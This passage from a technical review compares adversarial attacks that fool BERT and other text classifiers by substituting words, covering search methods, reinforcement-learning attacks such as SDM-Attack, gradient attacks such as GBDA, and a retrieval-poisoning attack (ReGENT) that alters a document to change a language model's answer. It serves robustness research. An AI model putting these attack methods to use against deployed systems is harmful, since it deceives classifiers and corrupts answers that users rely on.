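In this formula, x_d is the particle's current word, p_d is the word in its own best version, and g_d is the word in the swarm's best text. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the rounds. I is 1 if the two words match and −1 if they differ, and the particle copies with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v_d)). As printed, the formula makes copying less likely where the words differ. Copying has an effect only there, so the sign is probably an error.

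After copying, a particle may change one more word at random. The chance is 1 minus twice the share of words already changed, so it is 80% when a tenth of the words have changed and zero once half of them have. The benchmark's version tries every substitute for every word before it draws one, so the number of substitutes it tries can grow with 20 × 60 × W × T. Yoo and colleagues also had to fix both population methods, because combining two acceptable texts in the original versions could produce one that broke the constraints.

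### Success rates against BERT

The table gives the results for BERT in two of the search spaces. "Ranking by masking" orders words by the effect of replacing each with an unknown-word token.

| Search method | Yelp, word vectors: success | Queries | Words changed | MR, HowNet: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.18% | 48.8% | 49 |
| Ranking by masking | 33.2% | 187 | 6.48% | 53.6% | 58 |
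| PWWS | 35.3% | 259 | 4.36% | 73.6% | 205 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.06% | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Greedy search | 39.5% | 810 | 3.41% | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.20% | 81.2% | 632 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.61% | 82.4% | 2,039 |

Greedy search beat ranking by masking in all 15 comparisons, but the median gap was only 3 percentage points. The largest gap was 25 points, on MR with HowNet candidates, and the next largest was about 8.

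The order of replacements affects success even though a ranking attack can try every word on its list. Each replacement uses up some of the permitted difference from the original, and no word can change twice, so an attack that starts with useless replacements may be unable to make useful ones later.

A search can be called "joint" because it considers substitutes when ordering the words or because it updates that order after each change. PWWS does only the first, so its results help separate the two effects. On MR with HowNet, it gained 20 of the 25 points between ranking by masking and greedy search, so most of that gap did not depend on updating the order. On Yelp with word vectors, it gained only 2.1 of the 6.3 points. Long reviews often need more changes, which makes a fixed order more likely to become outdated. PWWS also used more queries than greedy search in 8 of the 15 comparisons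 and had a higher success rate in only two.

Random order lowered attack success by a median of only about 2 points compared with ranking by masking. The large losses came with HowNet candidates. On Yelp, for example, success fell from 92.3% to 72.3%. Random order hurt TextFooler far more in Jin and colleagues' test, which, unlike the benchmark, limited the share of words changed.

The choice of candidate words affected success more than the search method did. On Yelp, the success rate of ranking by masking rose from 33.2% to 92.3% when candidates came from HowNet instead of word vectors and the rule on word similarity was removed. No search method exceeded 47.2% with the word vectors.

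The population methods gained little in success rate for the number of queries they used. Particle swarm's success rate was 1.2 points higher than beam search's on average, but it used 6.3 times as many queries, even with one extreme case left out. Most of its advantage came from the Yelp reviews. The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search in only one of the 15 comparisons, and it used more queries in 11.

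### Fewer changes, but not from every joint search

To compare the quality of the altered texts, Yoo and colleagues used only texts that every method could attack, so that no attack's average included harder texts than another's. On Yelp with word vectors, beam search changed 3.20% of the words, while ranking by masking changed 6.48%, or about 5 words instead of 10 in a 150-word review. Beam search also kept the texts more similar to the originals (0.950 against 0.930) and raised perplexity less (20% against 44%).

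Particle swarm, the joint search with the highest success rate on these reviews, changed 6.61% of the words and raised perplexity by 47%. It altered the reviews about as heavily as plain ranking did. A likely reason is that a particle copies many changes at once from a successful text, whether or not each is needed, while greedy and beam search add one change at a time and stop as soon as the label flips.

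The comparison uses only shared texts, so it covers at most 29.9% of the Yelp reviews, the share on which random order fooled BERT. These reviews are presumably easier to attack. The benchmark does not show how many words beam search or particle swarm changed in the reviews that only they could attack.

### When there is almost nothing to search

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, object that the benchmark's constraints are too strict for research on search. They counted the neighbours of every word in the counter-fitted vocabulary. At a minimum similarity of 0.9, the average word has 0.72 neighbours, and words with at least one neighbour average 2.63. The part-of-speech and BERTScore tests then remove some of these. An attack with two or three options for a few words can try them all.

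Very crude attacks therefore came close to the success rates of more elaborate ones. One baseline went through the words in random order, tried one random substitute for each, and kept it if it helped the attack. It fooled BERT on 11.5% of the MR texts, using about 5 queries per text. Ranking by masking fooled BERT on 17.8%, and greedy search on 20.6%. When Berger and colleagues let the baseline make repeated passes over the text, it reached 17.3%.

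They then removed all the constraints and let every method choose from a word's 50 nearest neighbours. Nearly all the proper search methods now had success rates close to 100%, and the difference between them moved to the number of words changed:

| Search method, MR without constraints | Success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 99.6% | 20.2% | 173 |
| Ranking by masking | 99.6% | 16.6% | 154 |
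| PWWS | 99.6% | 10.0% | 894 |
| Greedy search | 100% | 9.2% | 1,112 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 100% | 8.9% | 2,504 |

The methods succeeded on nearly every text, so their averages cover nearly the same texts, easy and hard. Their comparison is therefore good evidence that choosing words and substitutes together can nearly halve the number of changes. PWWS again achieved most of this reduction without updating the order in which it replaces words. The altered texts are not realistic attacks, because many of a word's 50 nearest neighbours are poor substitutes.

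The paper's title also claims that "simple heuristics suffice", but this holds only for attack success. Without constraints, the repeated random baseline fooled BERT on 98.7% of the texts with 16 queries each, but it changed 37.5% of the words. Berger and colleagues also tested only the word-vector space. In the HowNet space, the benchmark did show a difference between search methods, and greedy search scored 25 points higher than ranking by masking on MR.

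*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tested a case between these extremes. It kept TextFooler's candidates and constraints but replaced its search with a local search. Like greedy search, local search makes the best available change at each step, but it can also restore an original word or swap one substitute for another. On MR, it raised the success rate against BERT from 78.6% to 92.9% and lowered the share of changed words from 10.0% to 8.6%. It also increased the queries from 128 to 614 and the perplexity of the altered texts from 408 to 533. The search method therefore makes a substantial difference when the constraints leave it alternatives to search.

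### Success within a limited number of queries

An attacker who pays for each query, or fears being noticed, cares about how often an attack succeeds within a limited number of queries. Yoo and colleagues measured this with limits of up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the ranking attacks' success rates rose quickly, but greedy and beam search overtook them as the number of queries grew. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm lagged behind.

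At the smallest query limits, random order beat ranking by masking or deletion because it uses no queries for ranking. On SNLI, ranking often used more queries than it saved. With word-vector candidates, a successful attack on SNLI took an average of 7 queries with greedy search and 22 with ranking by masking, because so few words had any substitutes that trying them all took fewer queries than ranking the words.

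*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) reduced the number of queries needed to rank words. For each word, the attack turns all the possible altered texts into vectors, groups similar ones into buckets, and queries the victim with one text from each bucket. The word's score is the largest drop multiplied by an importance weight from a separate network trained on other data. As in PWWS, the ranking takes substitutes into account, but the attack doesn't have to query them all. In the same search spaces as the attacks it was compared with, it used 75% fewer queries on average and lost less than 2% in success.

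These results suggest a simple trade-off, in which joint search succeeds more often and costs more. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, found a way around it. Their attack uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the queries made so far and uses it to predict how the victim will respond to texts it has not yet seen. The model treats two altered texts s and s′ as similar to the degree

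K(s, s′) = σ² ∏ᵢ exp(−1[wᵢ ≠ wᵢ′]/βᵢ),

where σ² is a scale factor and 1[wᵢ ≠ wᵢ′] is 1 if the texts have different words at position i and 0 if they have the same one. Each difference multiplies the similarity by exp(−1/βᵢ), so a small βᵢ marks a position where a change matters a great deal.

The attack updates its estimates of these values as new results come in. It learns which positions matter from the same queries that test substitutes, so it does not need a separate query for each word beforehand. At each step it considers texts that differ by one word from the best so far and tries those with the highest expected improvement. It splits long texts into blocks, deletes each block in turn to find the most important one, and starts there, which keeps a small part of the older ranking step. Once the label changes, a second stage searches for texts that still fool the victim with fewer changes.

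Lee and colleagues compared it with each older attack separately, using that attack's candidates and query limit. All these figures are for BERT:

| Dataset | Older attack | Success | Words changed | Queries | Bayesian attack: success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TextFooler | 93.5% | 11.1% | 461 | 99.8% | 9.6% | 319 |
| AG's News | TextFooler | 84.7% | 24.9% | 346 | 96.0% | 18.9% | 154 |
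| AG's News | PWWS | 57.1% | 18.3% | 367 | 77.4% | 17.8% | 217 |
| Yelp | Particle swarm | 98.8% | 10.6% | 86,611 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 283 |

Joint choice need not take more queries than ranking, at least when the attacker learns from every query. On the 262 texts where both PWWS and the Bayesian attack succeeded, PWWS changed 17.8% of the words and the Bayesian attack 14.0%. The gap is much smaller in the PWWS row, 18.3% and 17.8%, because those figures average over each attack's own successes. Some of the Bayesian attack's advantage must come from its second stage, which tries to remove changes and has no counterpart in PWWS or TextFooler.

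### Why greedy search does so well

A beam of eight can cost eight times as much as greedy search, but in the benchmark it raised the success rate by a median of only 2 points. In an appendix, Yoo and colleagues suggest that the problem may be "approximately submodular" for models like BERT. A function f on sets of changes is submodular if it has diminishing returns. For any set X inside a larger set Y, and any change e that is in neither,

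f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y).

Each change then helps most when the attacker has made few others. If adding a change never reduces the attacker's gain, a classical theorem guarantees that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain for a given number of changes.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) brought this idea to text attacks in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. They showed that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always finds it. They then proved that the attacker's objective is submodular for two simple kinds of network. One is a convolutional network with non-overlapping windows and non-negative output weights, attacked only with substitutes that raise its internal scores. The other is a recurrent network whose memory is a single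 number, also with conditions on its weights. Neither is much like BERT, and the proofs do not carry over to it.

Even where the theorem holds, greedy search can fail to change the label when the best set of changes would succeed. Suppose the best two changes would lower the correct label's probability from 0.90 to 0.40. Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of that 0.50 drop, but a drop of only 63% would leave the probability at about 0.58 and the label unchanged.

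The attack objective is not strictly submodular for BERT. Liu and colleagues give an example from an attack on a BERT classifier trained on IMDB reviews. One substitution raised the probability of the wrong label by 2.9 millionths on its own, but by 4.8 millionths after the attack had inserted the word "cinema". They also tested 300 texts, 100 each for a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, and found that the objective was submodular for only one, which was not a BERT text.

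The "funny and charming" review is also a violation, because removing "charming" has a larger effect once "funny" is gone. In the beam-search example, replacing A lowers the probability by 0.05 before B changes and by 0.30 afterward.

But a text fails the strict test if it has even one small violation. Yoo and colleagues suggest only that diminishing returns hold approximately, which could still be true, and none of these experiments measures how large the violations usually are for BERT. The evidence that they are often harmless is indirect. If interactions between words regularly misled greedy search, an attack that could undo its early choices should do much better. The local search of Liu and colleagues can undo them, but with HowNet candidates it fooled BERT on 94.2% of the IMDB reviews, compared with 91.2% for greedy search. On SST-2 and SNLI, the difference was less than one percentage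 point.

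## SDM-Attack: learning which word to change next

SDM-Attack is designed to apply what it learns from earlier attacks to new texts, whereas greedy search starts over with each text. Fang and colleagues train a model on many attacks, rewarding it for choices that work out well, and then use it to choose the next word to change.

### An attack as a sequence of decisions

SDM-Attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. Reinforcement learning suits tasks that require a series of decisions and whose outcome is clear only at the end. A word-substitution attack is such a task because the victim model's predicted label often changes only after several replacements.

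In SDM-Attack, the state is the original text with any changes made so far. At each step, the attack takes two actions: it picks a word to change, then picks a substitute. The resulting text is the next state. The attack repeats this until the label changes or no permitted changes remain.

The final signal is whether the label has changed. On its own, this is thin information to learn from. If an attack changes six words and succeeds, the final signal does not show which of the six mattered, or whether a clumsy one was needed. The reward therefore measures how much a change helps the attack and how much it harms the text:

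r = b₁ × (attack gain) − b₂ × (rise in language-model loss) − b₃ × (loss of similarity).

The attack gain is the fall in the victim's probability for the correct label. The language-model loss measures how badly a language model predicts the text. It is normally the logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of 0.10 means about 11% more perplexity, and a rise of 0.30 about 35% more. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ are 1, 1 and 0.2. Two substitutes for the same word might score as follows:

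| | Attack gain | Rise in loss | Loss of similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First substitute | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Second substitute | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The second substitute lowers the probability of the correct label slightly more, but its reward is much smaller because it makes the text less fluent. Similarity hardly affects the reward, since even a change that cut similarity from 1 to 0.53, the average for SDM-Attack's altered news stories, would lower the reward by only 0.09.

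However, the reward trains only the choice of which word to change. SDM-Attack picks the substitute greedily, keeping the best candidate, and the paper mentions only attack gain as the criterion for this step. If the attack uses that criterion alone, it inserts the second substitute and receives a reward of 0.03. Training can then teach the model to avoid changing that word, but not to use the better substitute.

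### How the choice of word improves

The model that chooses the word is called a policy. It reads the current text and gives each word a probability, and during training the attack draws words at random according to these probabilities, so it sometimes tries words that look unpromising. An algorithm called REINFORCE then adjusts the policy's parameters, θ:

θ ← θ + α Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ), where Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

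Here π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave action aₜ, the word it chose in state sₜ. The step size α sets how far the parameters move. Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from step t onwards, with the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, making later rewards count for less. The update makes a choice more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed it.

Suppose that in the review that calls a film "funny and charming", weakening "funny" earns a reward of only 0.02, because "charming" still supports the prediction, but weakening "charming" next earns 0.50. Changing "film" first earns 0.05 but doesn't help the next change, which earns 0.02. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward over two changes is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.47 when starting with "funny" and about 0.07 when starting with "film". Greedy search would start with "film" because it compares only immediate rewards. REINFORCE also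 gives "funny" partial credit for later rewards, so a policy that has seen enough similar reviews could learn to start there.

In principle, then, a learned policy could find attacks that are better than those from greedy search and need less computation. But the credit is noisy, because an early choice is credited with every later reward, including rewards for changes it did nothing to help. This noise averages out only over many attacks.

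### Results on six datasets

Fang and colleagues tested SDM-Attack against fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 texts from each of six datasets, and it had the highest success rate on every one. On IMDB, it succeeded on 91.4% of the reviews, changing 4.1% of the words with an average similarity of 0.82. TextFooler succeeded on 88.7%, changing 7.6% of the words with an average similarity of 0.76. In a 215-word review, SDM-Attack would change about 9 words and TextFooler about 16. Easier texts probably don't explain this difference, since SDM-Attack's average covers more reviews than TextFooler's.

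SDM-Attack's lead in success rate over the best older attack ranged from 0.6 percentage points on MNLI to 5.3 on Yelp. Some of these leads could be due to chance, which can produce a gap of about 2.6 points between two samples of 1,000 texts when both attacks have success rates near 90%, and about 3.6 points when the rates are near 78%.

This test is slightly too strict, because both attacks were run on the same texts and only the texts where exactly one succeeded can separate them. On Yelp, TextFooler failed on 95 of 1,000 reviews and SDM-Attack on about 42, so their outcomes differed on at most 137. If each attack were equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each of those reviews, a net lead of 23 would already be unusual. SDM-Attack led by 53, so the Yelp result is solid. On IMDB, its lead of 27 reviews over TextFooler passes the same test if both attacks failed on at least five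 reviews, which is very likely. On MNLI, the lead was 6 texts, which would exceed chance only if the outcomes differed on nine or fewer of the 1,000 texts. That is hard to believe of two different methods, so the MNLI result is a tie.

SDM-Attack was also tested with the same substitutes as BERT-Attack, so a better candidate set could not explain any difference in success. In two such comparisons, SDM-Attack succeeded on 76.2% and 84.3% of texts, against 74.6% and 83.2% for BERT-Attack. With 1,000 texts in each test, chance could produce gaps of three to four points at these success rates. So there is no firm evidence that the learned order fools BERT more often than BERT-Attack's fixed ranking when both choose from the same substitutes.

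Fang and colleagues also tested whether a policy carries over to data it was not trained on. In their results, a policy with no training at all succeeded on 58.9% of Yelp reviews, compared with about 96% for the trained attack and 90.5% for TextFooler. Training therefore raised success by about 37 points over an uninformed choice of words, but by only about 5 over TextFooler's ordinary ranking. The untrained figure is also the right baseline for judging transfer. If a policy trained on other texts succeeded on 80% of Yelp reviews, only about 21 of those points would come from its training.

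### How joint the attack is

SDM-Attack chooses a word before evaluating its substitutes, as ranking by deletion does, but training partly corrects this weakness. The policy receives its reward after the substitution, so it earns little for choosing an important word that has no useful substitute. It can therefore learn to prefer words with damaging substitutes without trying those substitutes first. PWWS gets the same information by testing every substitute on the victim model. The policy relies on an estimate learned from other texts, which may be wrong for an unusual text.

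The policy also takes the updated text as input after each change, so the order of changes can adapt. But the comparison with TextFooler and BERT-Attack cannot show how much this adaptation helps, because SDM-Attack also learns from earlier texts.

Fang and colleagues did not compare SDM-Attack with greedy search or beam search, which would have been more informative baselines. SDM-Attack beat TextFooler on IMDB by 2.7 points and changed 46% fewer words. In the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, greedy search beat a fixed ranking by similar margins (a median of 3 points, and 47% fewer words on Yelp). The experiments used different candidates and constraints, so the similarity is partly luck, but it makes it quite possible that plain greedy search would have done as well as the learned policy. Greedy search would have needed more queries per text but no training.

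### Learning the word and the substitute together

Three years before SDM-Attack, Zang and colleagues built an attack in *Learning to Attack* that learns both which word to change and which substitute to use. It starts afresh on each text, giving every word the same probability of selection and every substitute for a given word the same probability. It draws up to a quarter of the words and one substitute for each, then makes the substitutions one at a time, querying the victim model after each. If the label does not change, REINFORCE adjusts both sets of probabilities and the attack starts another round from the original text. A 20-word sentence takes at most five queries a round.

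The reward after each replacement is the total fall in the correct label's probability since the original text, which is a rough way to give credit. Suppose three replacements lower the probability by 0.20, 0 and 0.10. Their rewards are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, and with the paper's discount of 0.4, their totals are 0.33, 0.32 and 0.30. The second replacement gets more credit than the third, even though the second didn't lower the probability. Over many rounds with different draws, the useful words should still get more credit on average.

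This attack learns words and substitutes from the same rewards, but it is less adaptive than SDM-Attack in one respect. Its probabilities stay fixed during a round, so the choice of the third word does not depend on what the first two changes did to the text. The attack learns which words and substitutes tend to work on average, across the different changes they were combined with.

Zang and colleagues did, however, make the comparison that is missing for SDM-Attack. They paired their search with the candidates of each rival, so that only the search method differed. The victims were ALBERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, three pre-trained models from the generation after BERT, and each attack could use up to 1,000 queries per text. The learned attack had the higher success rate in every pairing, and needed fewer queries on average:

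| Rival search and its candidates | SST-2: rival | Learned | AG's News: rival | Learned | MNLI: rival | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, word vectors | 366 | 84 | 640 | 78 | 228 | 48 |
| PWWS, WordNet | 101 | 93 | 173 | 153 | 86 | 47 |
| Particle swarm, HowNet | 178 | 81 | 212 | 93 | 72 | 39 |

The large savings are over the population methods. The saving over PWWS was about 10% on the first two datasets and 45% on MNLI. This comparison, too, omits greedy search, which often needed fewer queries than PWWS in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues.

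The same team also tried an attacker who sees only labels. Every failed replacement then earns the same reward, −1, so the attacker can't tell how close it came to succeeding. To give the attack a better start, they trained a policy in advance against a stand-in victim whose probabilities they could see. This policy has to work on any text, so a small network on top of BERT estimates which words matter, and each word in the vocabulary has one set of probabilities for its substitutes. With HowNet candidates, the attack needed 51 queries on SST-2, compared with 159 for particle swarm.

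Zang and colleagues found that when the attacker could see probabilities, starting from such a policy brought only a marginal improvement compared with the extra running time. This matters for SDM-Attack because its main idea is to learn from earlier texts. If a search can find a text's weak points in about 80 queries, experience from other texts may not make it much more successful.

Another way to reuse experience is to attack a whole collection of texts at once. *ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) trains a policy that chooses a word, a type of change and the replacement in a single action. The attack then makes that change in every text that contains the word and does not yet fool the victim. If replacing "thanks" helps spam pass as ordinary mail in one message, it may help in hundreds. The policy makes all three choices jointly, but only among words that have passed a first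 stage. That stage deletes each frequent word from the texts that contain it, measures the average effect, and drops words that have none.

The victims were recurrent networks without pre-training. On texts that the policy had not seen in training, ReinforceBug usually beat TextFooler:

| Held-out texts | TextFooler: success | Words changed | ReinforceBug: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
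| Enron emails | 21.0% | 8.1% | 31.8% | 10.4% |
| Twitter spam | 12.6% | 9.2% | 12.7% | 13.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 39.3% | 4.0% | 46.2% | 5.8% |
| Toxic comments | 16.1% | 7.9% | 30.2% | 10.5% |

Once trained, SDM-Attack was also faster than TextFooler, taking about 39 hours for the Yelp reviews compared with 64. Its success rates on new texts from the same source were close to those on the training texts (31.8% against 33.2% on Enron, for example), so what the policy learned carried over.

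It is much less clear that learning produced the higher success. ReinforceBug can introduce typos, swap letters for lookalike symbols, add words and abbreviate months, while TextFooler can only use synonyms, which puts it at a disadvantage on misspelled tweets. ReinforceBug also changed a larger share of the words on all four datasets. However, ReinforceBug had to leave names and web addresses unchanged, a restriction TextFooler did not have.

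### Learning only the substitute

Some learned attacks reverse SDM-Attack's division of work, using a fixed rule to choose the position and a policy to choose the word. *The Silent Saboteur* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model that writes an answer. Its attack, ReGENT, alters one document so that the system retrieves it and the answer changes.

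ReGENT scores each position by how much deleting its word changes the document's relevance to the question. To this it adds a measure of how well earlier changes at that position worked, a bonus for rarely tried positions, and random noise. A policy then either replaces the highest-scoring word with one of several candidates or leaves it unchanged. The scores change as the attack proceeds, so the order is not fixed, although the policy does not determine it.

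When Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, ReGENT succeeded on 45 of 100 factual questions by changing 4.2% of the document's words, and on 47 of 100 questions about controversial topics by changing 3.1%. Human judges rated the altered documents 4.5 and 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness, and rated documents with inserted instructions, the usual alternative, below 2.

Song and colleagues did not compare the learned policy with a greedy choice of substitute, so the policy's contribution is unknown. Their experiments do show that other parts of the system mattered more than the details of the reward. The attacker cannot see how the real retriever scores documents, so they trained an imitation of it in two stages. Without the second stage, the success rate fell by more than half, to 21% and 22%. Removing the part of the reward that measures the document's influence on the answer lowered it only to 40% and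 44%, and with 100 questions, a drop that small could be due to chance.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, did measure the effect of training. Their attack ranks words by deletion, much as TextFooler does, and keeps the top three in a fixed order. In the second stage, it takes BERT's predictions for each position, as BERT-Attack does, but uses reinforcement learning to make them favour words that fool the victim. The training changes only 0.6 million of BERT's 110 million parameters. The attack can then try the 40 most probable words at each position.

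In the table, "accuracy" means BERT's accuracy after the attack. MNLI has two test sets, one from the same kinds of sources as its training texts (matched) and one from different kinds (mismatched).

| Dataset | Untrained: accuracy | Queries | Trained: accuracy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7% | 18 | 2.0% | 13 |
| MNLI, matched | 3.0% | 14 | 0.9% | 15 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 2.1% | 32 | 0.8% | 16 |

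Training removed more than half of the remaining correct answers, but few remained because the untrained attack already made BERT misclassify nearly every example. On MNLI, even the untrained attack left BERT with lower accuracy than the published results for TextFooler (9.6% and 8.3%) and BERT-Attack (7.9% and 7.0%). The query counts also exclude the queries that Chen and colleagues made during training, which went to the same BERT classifiers they later attacked. They argue that an attacker can train on a cheap offline model instead, but they did not do so in this test.

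Much of this success comes from loose limits on how the attack can change the text. The final reward gives no weight to similarity, and the attack does not check grammar, which the paper acknowledges. In the paper's example, BERT changes its answer because the attack replaces the full stop after "people" with the letter "g". A reader would take "peopleg" for a typing error, but the change is not a synonym substitution.

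SDM-Attack's reported share of changed words on SNLI, 5.1%, also needs careful interpretation, because changing one word in a typical eight-word sentence already changes about 12% of it. The figure makes sense if the count includes the first sentence of each pair, which the attack does not change. The rates for TextFooler (18.5%) and BERT-Attack (12.4%) match their original papers and appear to count only the altered sentence. SDM-Attack therefore probably changes about as many words as BERT-Attack, even though its reported rate is less than half as high.

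These attacks all use reinforcement learning, but they apply it to different decisions:

| Attack | Choice of word | Choice of substitute | Does the choice of word adapt to earlier changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDM-Attack | Learned | Greedy | Yes |
| Zang and colleagues | Learned | Learned | Only between rounds |
| ReinforceBug | Learned, after a first selection by deletion | Learned, in the same action | Yes |
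| ReGENT | Scoring rule | Learned | Yes |
| RL-ATTACK | Ranking by deletion | Learned, then greedy among the top 40 | No |

None of the experiments trains two versions of the same attack that differ only in whether they choose the word and the substitute together.

### Learning to rewrite the whole text

Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, trained a network to rewrite the whole text instead of changing it word by word. They first trained it on five million pairs of paraphrases, with some misspellings mixed in. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a low probability for the correct label (weight 1), similar meaning (0.5) and similar spelling (0.25). Weighted rewards for damage and text quality therefore predate SDM-Attack.

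They reduced the noise in REINFORCE by subtracting the reward of the network's default output, the text it writes when it always takes the most probable next word, from the reward of each sampled rewrite. Suppose the default's reward is 0.8 and two sampled rewrites have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7. Plain REINFORCE would make both rewrites more likely, the first slightly more so. Subtracting the default's reward leaves 0.1 and −0.1, so the second rewrite becomes less likely.

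Reinforcement learning made a large difference here. On IMDB, the paraphrasing network cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 90% to about 56% without it and to 18.5% with it. Human judges gave 94.6% of the successful rewrites their original label, but rated similarity at 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. This suggests that the rewrites often kept a review's sentiment but lost some of its content.

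Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a pre-trained paraphrasing model in a similar way but with stricter limits on damage to the text. SDM-Attack's formula lets a large enough attack gain outweigh any loss of similarity, whereas theirs gives no reward to a rewrite that contradicts the original, has a similarity below 0.8, or is not judged acceptable English by a language model, however much it damages the victim's prediction. A further penalty keeps the trained model close to the original paraphraser.

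The model generated 48 versions of each short film review. For 85.5% of the reviews, at least one version fooled the victim model and passed every test. A competing attack that used 52 queries on average succeeded on 67.7%. As with RL-ATTACK, the count of 48 does not include training.

During development, the model learned to soften a sentence by adding "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end, and Roth and colleagues had to add a rule against it. They also had to limit how much the length could change, because the model could otherwise pass the automatic tests with very short sentences. A model that writes freely can exploit any gap between these tests and what a reader would accept. SDM-Attack has less room to do this because it can only choose words from a prepared list.

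## Gradient and sampling attacks that treat all positions at once

Greedy search and SDM-Attack alter a text one word at a time, so early choices limit later ones. An attacker can instead adjust all positions together. Gradient attacks represent the words as numbers, adjust all the numbers slightly at each step to improve the attack, and convert the result back into words. Sampling attacks move randomly between altered texts, making some changes and undoing others, and keep the best text they find.

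### GBDA: a table of word probabilities

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack). GBDA represents a text as a table of scores, Θ, with a row for every position and a column for every token in the victim's vocabulary. Softmax turns each row into probabilities. Initially, the original token in each row scores 12 or 15 and all others score 0. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, these scores give the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%, respectively. A 200-token review needs a table of six million numbers, which Guo and colleagues concede is excessive when most attacks need only a few changes.

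Drawing one token for each position gives an ordinary text, but a slight change in a score usually leaves that text the same, so a gradient method has no useful gradient. GBDA therefore gives the victim model blends of words. Models such as BERT first convert each token into a vector, and they can also process an average of several vectors. If a position is 70% "good" and 30% "fine", the model receives 0.7 times the vector for "good" plus 0.3 times the vector for "fine". No word has that vector, but the model's output now changes smoothly with the percentages.

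A formula called the Gumbel-softmax sets the percentages so that they imitate a random draw. The weight of token j at position i is

π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T),

where g is random noise and T is a "temperature". Suppose only two tokens matter, and their scores with noise are 2 and 1. At T = 1 their weights are 73% and 27%, but at T = 0.1 the first has more than 99.99%. A low temperature keeps the blends close to real words.

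GBDA then adjusts the whole table to reduce a single loss:

L(Θ) = E[ℓ(π̃)] + λ_lm NLL(π̃) + λ_sim ρ(x, π̃).

- E[ℓ(π̃)] is the misclassification term, averaged over random draws. For each draw, ℓ = max(φ_y − max φ_k + κ, 0), where φ_y is the victim's raw score for the correct label and max φ_k is its highest score for a wrong one. The term reaches zero once a wrong label leads by the margin κ.
- NLL(π̃) is the fluency term, which rises with the text's perplexity.
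- ρ(x, π̃) is 1 minus the BERTScore between the original text x and the altered one, with rare words counting for more.
- λ_lm and λ_sim set the weights of fluency and similarity. Guo and colleagues used 1 for fluency and between 20 and 200 for similarity.

When the misclassification term reaches zero, only the other two terms still affect the table, and they pull it back towards fluent text that resembles the original. SDM-Attack's reward also weighs damage against quality, but the attack must make a change before it can score it. GBDA's gradient estimates the effect of every token at every position in one pass.

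Guo and colleagues took 100 such steps for each text, then drew texts from the finished table until one fooled the victim, up to a limit of 100. They also tested an attacker without access to the victim's gradients. This attacker builds the table on a fine-tuned GPT-2, tries up to 1,000 draws on BERT, and needs to see only BERT's labels. On MNLI, both versions of the attack altered the second sentence of each pair.

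| Dataset | BERT's accuracy before | After, using BERT's gradients | Similarity | After, using GPT-2's gradients | Similarity | Queries to BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 95.1% | 3.5% | 0.80 | 8.8% | 0.69 | 107 |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.4% | 0.94 | 2.6% | 0.83 | 43 |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 1.8% | 0.96 | 8.5% | 0.92 | 116 |
| MNLI, matched | 84.6% | 5.5% | 0.82 | 2.3% | 0.75 | 37 |

On Yelp and MNLI, the attacker with less access succeeded more often, probably because it drew more samples. If 1% of the texts drawn from a table fool the victim, 100 draws will include at least one such text 63% of the time, and 1,000 draws almost always will. The lower similarities suggest that these attacks also changed the texts more.

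The surrogate can be trained on different data from the target model. With a GPT-2 trained on Yelp reviews, the attack cut the accuracy of a BERT trained on IMDB from 93.0% to 11.1%. With the datasets swapped, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 26.1%.

On IMDB, GBDA left BERT with lower accuracy than TextFooler and BERT-Attack did, but the comparison probably involves different copies of BERT, as well as different candidates and limits. The figures Guo and colleagues give for TextFooler and BERT-Attack are identical to those Li and colleagues published for a BERT with 90.9% accuracy before the attack, whereas GBDA attacked one with 93.0%.

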